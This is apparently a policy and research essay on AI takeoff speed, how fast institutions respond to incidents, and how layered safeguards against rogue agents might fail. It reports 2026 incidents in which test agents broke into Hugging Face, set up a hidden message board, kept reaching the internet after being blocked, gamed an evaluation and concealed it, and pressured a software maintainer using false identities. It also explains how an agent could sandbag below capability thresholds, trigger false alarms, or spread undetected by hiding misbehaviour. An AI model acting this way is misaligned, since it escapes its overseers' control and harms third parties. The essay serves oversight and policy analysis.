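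*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers this later stage. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and two of the most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper describes the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. It argues that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence about the present.

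For the period after full automation, they rely on a study of three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its central estimates of r, Eth and Davidson's measure of the returns to research, range from 1.2 to 1.9, which puts d between about 0.2 and 0.5. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

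A shortage of computing power for experiments may be the most serious obstacle to a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, because small experiments may miss what matters most in the largest models.

Full automation would also raise the starting speed, so a takeoff could be fast at first even if it later fizzled. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people.

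AI progress might also accelerate only in narrow areas. Cunningham and colleagues think it could soon speed up on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and making programs run faster, but not much on anything else. Some of these gains are limited, since a program that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can improve only twofold. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that progress in biology may depend on slow and costly results from the physical world.

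### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they answer different questions. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that AI research will become fully automated in the current period. He gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

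In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR asked directly about acceleration, which neither forecast does. The question was whether the growth of effective computing power, which combines more computing with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of prediction) gave it 8 per cent. They answered before most of the recent increase in automation.

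*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a broader process in which a richer economy also pays for more research. If software research is fully automated and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is automated, the model reaches infinite growth within six years. This result depends on the model's assumptions and does not predict when anyone will automate that much research.

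The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The panel used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Clark's forecast and the panel's could both be right if AI automated its own research long before it mastered everything else. But if automated research led quickly to superintelligence, the panel's forecast of 2050 would be far too late.

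### What the data imply about d

The data up to September 2026 suggest that d is below zero for the current mix of human and AI researchers, with a central estimate of roughly −0.4. They are much weaker evidence about d after full automation. Eth and Davidson's range of −1 to 0.5 is still reasonable, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates support the upper end only if computing power for experiments does not become a bottleneck.

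The exponent may also change as AI improves. In the standard equation, growth heads towards infinity at a fixed date if d stays above zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity in this way, which would require the time between generations of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training runs at leading companies can now take three months or more, so d could be positive for several generations and then fall as training time became the limit. Those generations might still be enough to take AI from human level to well beyond it, which would matter a great deal to anyone maintaining a safeguard.

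Outsiders would probably be late to notice a positive d. On the curve with d at 0.5, the second doubling is only 35 days shorter than the first. Published estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon differ by about that much, so a real acceleration of this size could look like ordinary disagreement between measurements. The companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, as Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to do.

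## How quickly institutions notice and respond

Noticing a takeoff late would matter less if institutions could then respond quickly. Their speed depends heavily on whether they already exist. Governments have often needed decades to create nuclear safeguards, but an existing organisation with staff and legal powers can raise an alarm within weeks.

### Creating an institution

Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. They opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. By then, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had joined the United States in testing nuclear weapons, so the treaty recognised five nuclear powers. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, 52 years after Hiroshima.

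Measuring the delay from 1945 is somewhat misleading for the Additional Protocol, which was a response to Iraq's secret nuclear programme, but even that response took six years. Much of the delay was political, since engineers knew how to measure plutonium long before governments agreed on whose to measure.

Governments have occasionally responded much faster. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that obliges its members to warn other countries of a nuclear accident whose radiation might cross a border. It came into force a month later. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which ordered every country to make financing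 terrorism a crime.

These measures were easier to set up than an inspectorate would be. The Chernobyl convention could take effect once three countries had agreed to be bound by it, whereas the Pandemic Agreement needs 60. The convention required governments only to pass on a warning, not to admit inspectors. The Security Council could impose Resolution 1373 without ratification, although governments then had to write and enforce the laws. Both measures relied on an existing organisation and followed a disaster that had just shown why they were needed.

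A duty to warn other countries about an escaped AI agent might therefore take only months to agree after an obvious disaster, but an inspectorate for data centres would probably take years. Governments reacted fairly quickly to the AI incidents of summer 2026, though so far mostly by making statements. On 21 September, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted their call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. The international atomic agency that President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 took three and a half years to open.

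### Raising the alarm over COVID-19

WHO was more than 70 years old when COVID-19 appeared, so its response is a fair test of an established institution. On 31 December 2019, it picked up a report of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree whether to declare an international emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, 30 days after the first report, and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 71 days after it.

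The emergency declaration was the highest formal alarm WHO could raise, and the word "pandemic" had no legal effect. But many governments waited until March to close schools or ban gatherings. Between the two announcements, confirmed cases rose from about 7,800 to about 118,000, doubling every ten or eleven days. Wider testing explains some of the rise, and the true totals were higher throughout. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events at the request of WHO's member countries, called February 2020 a lost month.

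Some parts of the response were much faster than others. Chinese scientists had published the genetic sequence of the virus by 11 January, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. But no patient received a fully tested vaccine outside a trial until 8 December 2020, 343 days after the first report. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. Better AI might have saved a few days on the design, but it could not have made volunteers develop immunity sooner.

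### The AI incidents of 2026

On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* explains that OpenAI had set the agents a difficult hacking challenge called ExploitGym, and that they looked for solutions on Hugging Face and on another company's platform. No human directed the individual steps.

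| Days after the attack began | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 5 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it |
| 9 | OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents |
| 46 | OpenAI and independent investigators published reports |
| 72 | A UN scientific panel published its assessment |
| 97 | American agencies published voluntary practices for such incidents |

When an autonomous AI agent breached Hugging Face, the company itself was the first to notice. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise, and that a combination of such warnings revealed the attack. The company then used AI to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards against misuse in leading commercial models blocked some of its requests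 because the requests contained real attack commands, so it ran the analysis on GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent ran on. OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement. During those four days, nobody knew which company to ask to switch the agents off. Hugging Face was still able to remove the intruder from its own systems without knowing who was responsible.

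The nine-day figure understates OpenAI's delay, because its staff had seen signs of trouble in May. According to Engadget, they found that agents were using a tool for distributing software packages as an improvised message board, and blocked it. The agents kept finding ways to reach the internet during May and June. In early July their heavy use of the tool caused an outage, but the managers who dealt with it did not know about the message board or realise that communication between agents mattered. Even counting from the last day of May, OpenAI took 50 days to work out what was going on. The company had much of the information it needed, but that information had not reached the people making the decisions.

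Outsiders learned the details only because OpenAI gave them access. Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two from METR and one a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents had used the unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period the investigators examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). That is far too many for a few people to read in a day.

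News of other incidents took longer to reach the people affected. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their agents had also hacked companies after mistakenly being given internet access during tests. The Australian government learned of the access in an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after 84 days. In September, Google confirmed an intrusion that had taken place in May, at least 93 days earlier.

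These figures measure different intervals. OpenAI's nine days ended when the company understood its own role, and Australia's 84 days ended when the government found out. Google's figure ended with a public confirmation, though Google may have known much earlier. None of them is a full response lag, which ends only with effective action. But a government cannot order a response until it knows there is a problem, and 84 days is far longer than the 24 hours in WHO's rule for outbreaks. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cyber security, told the International Bar Association that the institutions responsible for safety lack the developers' expertise and insight into what happens inside the models.

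The UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, had similar trouble with its own tests in July. Advanced agents given a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* counts 19 such actions. In one, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute published its account on 4 August.

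The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards to see what the agents could do at their most capable, so the 8 per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary AI products. It is more worrying as evidence about monitoring, because experts were running a planned test of agents they knew could hack. By October the institute had described extra layers of network isolation and real-time monitoring, and warned that no single layer would be enough.

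### What outside observers could see

Bollinger and colleagues examined how well people outside the companies could detect a loose agent. In findings published on 23 June 2026, 18 days before the attack on Hugging Face, they concluded that public information can reveal anomalies but cannot, on its own, detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They also wrote that nobody had yet tested these detection methods against a confirmed loss of control. The most useful evidence, such as a model's internal logs, belongs to the companies.

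The 2026 attack seems to support this. Hugging Face detected it with its own security records, and OpenAI identified the agents internally. Some of the evidence would have matched the signs that Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees considered most reliable. One is a mismatch between an agent's ability and its goal, such as using a state intelligence service's skills for something trivial. Breaking into a company for help with a test is a good example, but an observer who saw only the break-in would not have known about the test.

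Bollinger and colleagues consider the connection between an agent and the computers that run its model the most promising place to watch for rogue agents. Advanced models need a lot of computing power for every step of reasoning, and a few cloud companies supply most of it. An agent that depends on these companies has to keep contacting them, so they could notice unusual traffic. But today these companies mostly do not look for rogue agents, and the method would fail against an agent that ran entirely on its own machines.

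Experience can also make people slower to notice problems. As agents prove useful, their operators check the results less carefully and lose track of what the agents have done. The response lag might therefore be longer for an agent with a good record than for a new one, even if the monitoring software had improved in the meantime.

### What can change during a lag

A simple formula shows why the same delay can matter a little or a great deal. If a quantity doubles every D days, then during a lag of L days it grows by a factor of

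2^(L/D)

The table applies this to some of the delays above. A doubling time of 120 days is close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon. Seven days is about the length of the ninth doubling on the fast takeoff curve when d is 0.5. Thirty days is an intermediate value.

| Lag | Growth if D = 120 days | If D = 30 days | If D = 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (OpenAI identifies its agents) | 1.05 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
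| 46 days (independent reports) | 1.3 times | 2.9 times | 95 times |
| 84 days (Australia learns of the Medicare access) | 1.6 times | 7 times | 4,096 times |
| 184 days (Chernobyl convention in force) | 2.9 times | 70 times | 82 million times |

At the present pace of AI progress, an institution that takes 84 days to learn of a problem can still produce useful findings, because AI systems will have improved only somewhat in that time. If AI capabilities doubled every week, the systems it investigated would be obsolete by the time it learned of the problem.

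These numbers illustrate scale and do not measure danger. An AI whose time horizon is 4,096 times as long is not 4,096 times as likely to kill anyone, and no real quantity could double every week for half a year without reaching a limit. The growth also describes the best systems in the laboratories. An agent that escaped at the start of the lag might not improve at all during it if it could not retrain itself, though it would still benefit if it could secretly use the newer models.

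The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same throughout the lag. If progress is accelerating, a lag of the same length allows more growth the later it starts. On the curve with d at 0.5, an 84-day lag that begins on day 0 lets capability grow 1.6-fold, the same as with a steady doubling time of 120 days. If the lag begins on day 300, capability grows about 18-fold. An institution that coped well with several early incidents could therefore respond far too late to the next one, even if its lag hadn't changed.

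Rearranging the formula gives the longest delay that still leaves a safeguard effective. Suppose engineers expect a containment system to hold until AI is eight times as capable as it is today. That is three doublings, so they have three doubling times to notice the growth and replace the system. They have 360 days if capability doubles every 120 days, and 21 days if it doubles every week. The IAEA similarly tries to match its detection goals to the time needed to make a bomb, but the chemistry of plutonium, unlike AI capability, changes very little from year to year.

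### Spread before symptoms

Hidden spread can matter as much as speed. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Christophe Fraser and colleagues asked when health workers can stop an epidemic by isolating people who are visibly ill. The answer depends on R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. It also depends on θ, the share of those infections passed on by people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them.

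Suppose health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. They prevent all the later infections and none of the earlier ones, so each case still infects R0 × θ others on average. The outbreak shrinks only if

R0 × θ < 1

If a disease has an R0 of 3 and health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear, the outbreak's course depends on how much transmission happens before symptoms. If a tenth does, each case infects 0.3 others, and 1,000 cases lead to 300, then 90, then 27. If half does, each case infects 1.5 others, and 1,000 cases lead to 1,500, then 2,250, then 3,375. Isolating the sick is enough at this R0 only if the share of transmission before symptoms (θ) is below one third. People with SARS infected few others before they fell ill, which helps explain why isolation worked against it in 2003. COVID-19 spread much more before symptoms.

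Isolation is never perfect in practice. If it prevents only three quarters of the infections that would occur after symptoms appear, each case of the disease with a θ of 0.1 would still infect 3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) others, or about 0.98, so the outbreak would barely shrink. Health workers can do better by tracing each patient's contacts and quarantining them before they have symptoms, which Fraser and colleagues also included in their model.

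An AI agent that copies itself to other computers resembles an infection in some ways. R0 would be the number of further copies that each copy makes if nobody interferes, and a symptom would be anything that lets a hosting company recognise a copy and shut it down. If an agent behaved normally until it had finished copying itself, θ would be 1, and shutting down misbehaving copies would not slow the spread, however quickly the hosting company acted.

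A response lag that is long compared with the copying time raises θ just as deception does, even if the agent hides nothing. For example, if an agent makes all its copies within ten minutes and the hosting company takes an hour to react to an alarm, the spread is over before the isolation begins. A slower agent could therefore be easier to contain than a fast one, even if it were better at deception.

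The comparison with disease has limits, some of which favour defenders. Unlike a virus, an agent might choose when to reveal itself. But copies of an agent have much more in common than patients do, so once investigators understand one copy, they may be able to search for the others by their files or network traffic. A cloud company can also switch off thousands of machines at once. Every copy needs computing power that somebody has to pay for. If agents could not get money, chips or a copy of the model's weights, R0 would fall below 1 and the outbreak would end, even if nobody could detect it.

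According to Engadget, OpenAI listed agents "adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the Hugging Face attack. Some agents objected to a task on ethical grounds, but others continued it in their place. Isolating one misbehaving agent would not have been enough while the message board stayed open. A rule that kept the agents apart would have worked better, and OpenAI had intended to have one.

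### How the UN panel read the summer's events

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess the technology. Ten days before the attack on Hugging Face, the panel warned that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. It then made the attack the subject of its first special brief. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions for loss of control: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it and the opportunity to do so. The International AI Safety Report lists much the same three. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

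The panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It doubts that safeguards designed today will work once agents understand and can plan around them, and says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

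The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. It does not predict a disaster. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its page about the brief, the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel's argument is right, but a failure in July does not prove that better safeguards would fail either.

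*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is more cautious about the evidence. It reviews 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three of the authors independently judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated a study "speculative" if it clearly failed on any of these criteria. Most of the others had enough weaknesses to be rated only "weak".

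| Property | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Agency, or pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible |
| Learning a different goal from the intended one | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances | Weakly implausible |
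| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because the two studies disagree |

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to grade the quality of the evidence, not to estimate a probability. A property can get this grade because the experiments were artificial, even if they all found it. Some grades also depend on how strictly the evidence is scored. Situational awareness would become weakly plausible with more generous scoring and highly implausible with stricter scoring. However, Uuk and colleagues think their sample probably contains too many striking positive results, because those attract more attention, and even that sample did not support a stronger conclusion.

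The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Uuk and colleagues covered AI systems available up to mid-2025, so they did not consider the incidents of summer 2026. Their most common complaint was that results from artificial experiments might not hold in the real world, and they doubted that researchers could responsibly run a realistic experiment on the most dangerous properties. In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally ran something like such an experiment, with few scientific controls, in which a real company was attacked.

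The incidents are much stronger evidence for some properties than for others. Agents gamed an evaluation and tried to conceal it, which is good evidence of reward hacking and at least some evidence of deception. An agent also tried to persuade the software volunteer through pressure, but failed. The accounts of the Hugging Face attack provide little evidence about whether an agent could copy itself and survive without its developer, the ability that would matter most for an AI outbreak.

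They are also weak evidence that the agents had formed their own goals. The agents were still trying to complete the challenge OpenAI had set them, by a route OpenAI had not approved. An agent that cheats on a test can do real damage, but it is different from one that hides a long-term aim and waits for its chance. Global Issues reports that some of the agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the benefit of the group. This is harder to explain as ordinary cheating, and it fits poorly with the common assumption that an agent will always try to preserve itself.

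Bengio's contrast with a laboratory also needs qualifying, because although the agents broke into a real company, they started from an OpenAI research test with limited protections. The events show that active safeguards on computer networks can fail for weeks without the right people noticing. They did not test a locked vault, a code-locked warhead or a DNA supplier's screening, so the panel's remark about unravelling safeguards should not be applied to those.

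Definitions of loss of control also differ. Uuk and colleagues say that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control during the attack, because it could do neither. Under the stricter definition, which requires that control be difficult or impossible to regain, the attack was a serious failure of control but not a loss of control.

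Governments that want better evidence before they act face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". According to UN India's *AI explained*, they need reliable data before they write rules, but by the time they have enough, the technology may have moved on. Uuk and colleagues' careful review came out about 15 months after the newest systems it covered. If capability doubles every 120 days, it grows about 14-fold in 15 months.

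## How to weigh the two arguments

Much of the case for relying on safeguards rests on their number. Suppose a rogue agent has to get past five barriers, each of which fails 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. People who expect a fast takeoff in effect deny that the failures are independent, because they think the takeoff alone could defeat every barrier (a common-cause failure).

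If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a takeoff, the chance of total failure rises to about 10.03 per cent. With ten barriers instead of five, it would be 10.00 per cent. Adding barriers hardly changes the risk when a single cause can defeat them all. These inputs are illustrative, like those in the calculations that follow, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about AI safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai list seven conditions that might defeat several techniques at once, including extreme or discontinuous growth in AI capability. They tentatively conclude that the techniques they studied share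 many, but by no means all, of their weaknesses.

Nuclear engineers have faced this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from the operating record of commercial power plants that common-cause failures are a significant reason safety systems become unavailable. Engineers therefore try to avoid counting every back-up at full value, which overlooks shared failures, or giving back-ups no credit, which leaves them unable to tell which improvements would help.

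### What lowers the risk

Some passive barriers might survive a takeoff. Let q be the probability that they do. The chance that an attempt by a rogue agent succeeds is then

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)p^n

Here c is the chance that the attempt comes during a takeoff that defeats all the active safeguards. Otherwise the agent faces n independent barriers, each failing with probability p. The table's starting values are c = 10 per cent, q = 50 per cent, p = 20 per cent and n = 5.

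| Change | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 5.03% |
| Ten barriers instead of five | 5.00% |
| Each barrier fails 10% of the time instead of 20% | 5.00% |
| c falls to 5% | 2.53% |
| q rises to 90% | 1.03% |
| c falls to 5% and q rises to 90% | 0.53% |

Most of the dispute is therefore about c and q, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is quite likely can still trust the safeguards if q is close to 1. But anyone who thinks a superintelligence could persuade any guard to let it through will put q much lower, and will worry even if c is small.

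The risk is higher than it first appears, for two reasons. First, an agent might be more likely to attempt a catastrophe during a takeoff. If a takeoff has a 10 per cent chance of happening and makes an attempt three times as likely, then c is 25 per cent. Second, an agent can choose between nuclear weapons and pathogens. If the passive barriers around nuclear weapons had a 95 per cent chance of holding and those around pathogens had a 60 per cent chance, the chance of both holding would be only 57 per cent, assuming independence.

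Ordinary improvements matter more where the existing barriers are poor. If each of the five barriers failed half the time, the risk would be 7.8 per cent, and two more barriers of the same quality would cut it to 5.7 per cent. DNA screening, which many buyers can still avoid, is probably closer to this case than warhead locks are. Ordinary improvements also matter more if a fast takeoff is unlikely. With five such barriers and c at 1 per cent, about six-sevenths of the risk would come from ordinary failures.

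### Three speeds of takeoff

In the formula, a takeoff either defeats the active safeguards or doesn't. The table is less crude because it adds a moderate takeoff that lasts about six months to two years.

| | Slow (over two years) | Moderate (six months to two years) | Fast (days to months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive safeguards, such as vaults and isolated networks | Mostly hold. Owners have time to fix weaknesses, but might come to trust an AI enough to let it in. | Mostly hold. Physical barriers need no warning, but codes, lists and software checks may fall out of date. | Uncertain. They need no time to respond, so they hold unless the AI can break through them or persuade someone to open them. |
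| Active safeguards, such as inspections and incident response | Usually hold. AI changes only somewhat during a lag of weeks or months. | Hold in part. An organisation with staff and legal powers may act in time, but one that must first negotiate probably won't. | Mostly fail. Only automatic responses are quick enough. |
| New institutions for AI agents | Can hold. Governments have years to build them, if they start. | Hold only if they are nearly ready when the takeoff begins. | Fail unless they already exist and can act without asking permission. |

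Early preparation probably makes the most difference in a moderate takeoff. Governments could start late and still finish preparing in time if takeoff were slow, but they would have to rely almost entirely on whatever already existed if it were fast.

Outbreak response is a partial exception to the failure of active safeguards in a fast takeoff. Health agencies have to keep up with the spread of an infection, which doesn't speed up when AI research does. They could still fail to contain a pathogen that an advanced AI had designed to spread before symptoms appeared.

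Governments would like to know which kind of takeoff they face. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for telling ordinary technological change from a break with the past:

- whether simple trends still predict how well AI performs;
- whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm;
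- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether labour markets, schools and laws can adapt within years.

In 2026 the evidence on most of these tests still favoured ordinary change, since capability scores were rising steadily, chips were scarce and people supervised AI research. The summer's incidents make the audit test harder to judge. But the tests may give little warning of an accelerating takeoff.

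Makrehchi also argues that societies have eventually absorbed every great disruption, including the Black Death, the printing press and nuclear weapons. But none of these could improve itself, as AI might, so they are weak evidence about AI. He accepts that AI carries extreme risks, and warns that treaties like those used in arms control may be too slow for it.

### Deciding without knowing the speed

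Under a precautionary rule, people avoid actions that might cause an irreversible catastrophe, even if they can't say how likely the catastrophe is. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, applies such a rule to AI companies. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver needs to stop, not just slow down.

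Michael Vermeer, whose RAND team could not rule out extinction by AI, rejects this reasoning. He writes in Scientific American that shutting down AI development makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. Since people care a great deal about those benefits, he thinks they shouldn't give them up to avoid a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe.

There are good objections to Vermeer's argument, which works better against a permanent shutdown than against a delay of a year or two. A temporary stop would postpone the benefits of AI, while extinction would end them for good, so people who value those benefits highly also have a reason to protect them. Some people would clearly accept a delay. According to AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 have signed an open letter supporting a moratorium on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme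 risks. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone could build, perhaps unintentionally, an AI with all four of the capabilities it would need to wipe out humanity.

An expected-value calculation can make the trade-off more precise. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, so that a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For a catastrophe that killed 1 per cent of humanity, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 7.5 percentage points. A person's view of delay may therefore depend heavily on whether they worry mainly about extinction or about smaller catastrophes.

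This calculation counts only people alive now, and giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case against risking extinction. The method's weakness is that the threshold probability for extinction is far smaller than the uncertainty in any forecast, so someone could justify almost any cost by inventing a tiny probability of a large enough disaster.

Both rules require a separate estimate of what a delay would achieve. If one careful company stopped and a careless one overtook it, the risk could rise. This matters even under the precautionary rule, because stopping is the cautious choice only if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

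Governments can avoid some of these problems by choosing measures that would be worth having in every case, even if no AI ever went rogue. Vermeer recommends several such measures, including fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. Fewer warheads would also limit the damage at any speed of takeoff, and no agent could quickly reverse the reduction. Keeping AI away from launch authority and extending DNA screening to every buyer would also be worthwhile in every case.

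These measures are easy to defend but may not be enough. Most limit the means of causing a catastrophe or the damage it would do. Safety research might make an agent less likely to attempt one. None of them makes a fast takeoff less likely. Governments and companies would have to slow AI development to do that.

### Agreeing the response in advance

If a takeoff is too fast for people to deliberate, they can agree on a response beforehand. American stock exchanges already do this. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes without anyone having to decide at the time. A similar rule for AI might pause an agent that copied its own weights, or stop a training run once the model passed a certain test. The response lag would shrink to the time needed to detect the problem and carry out the order.

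Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed something close to this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the law to block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and gives no values for them. Without values, the rule cannot be automatic, because officials would have to argue about each case. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival governments to exchange warnings about sabotage, which would also save time in a crisis.

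False alarms are a serious objection to automatic responses. Suppose 1,000 data centres each had a detector that wrongly reported an escaped agent on one day in a thousand. They would produce 365 false alarms a year. If there were one real escape a year and the detectors caught 90 per cent of escapes, only about one alarm in 400 would be real, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. If each site had two detectors and acted only when both agreed, false alarms would fall to about one every three years, and the system would still catch 81 per cent of escapes. But this works only if the two detectors make mistakes independently, and two copies of the same software would mostly make the same mistakes.

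The response should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing one agent for an hour does little harm, so a company can tolerate many false alarms, but cutting off a data centre that hospitals rely on requires better evidence. No automatic system should start an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Governments that threatened to sabotage one another's AI projects would also need a person to judge warnings before they attacked.

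A capable agent could exploit a trigger as well. It might do badly on a test to stay below a threshold, or set off false alarms until people turned the trigger off.

### Using AI to watch AI

AI monitors could speed up detection, and Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. The main danger is again a common-cause failure. If a monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions, a second copy that misses the same ones adds nothing. But if the second monitor were a cruder one that missed 40 per cent for unrelated reasons, the two together would miss only 4 per cent. This is why Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing techniques.

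Companies tend to have the opposite incentive, because their newest model is usually their best monitor and is already installed. Simple software that limits which machines an agent can contact is less impressive, but it doesn't share the agent's training, and the agent can't persuade it to ignore its rules.

### Slowing development

Slowing AI down would help every active safeguard. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger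 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed the request, describing it as preparation for future coordination.

Amodei went further two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

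1. AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

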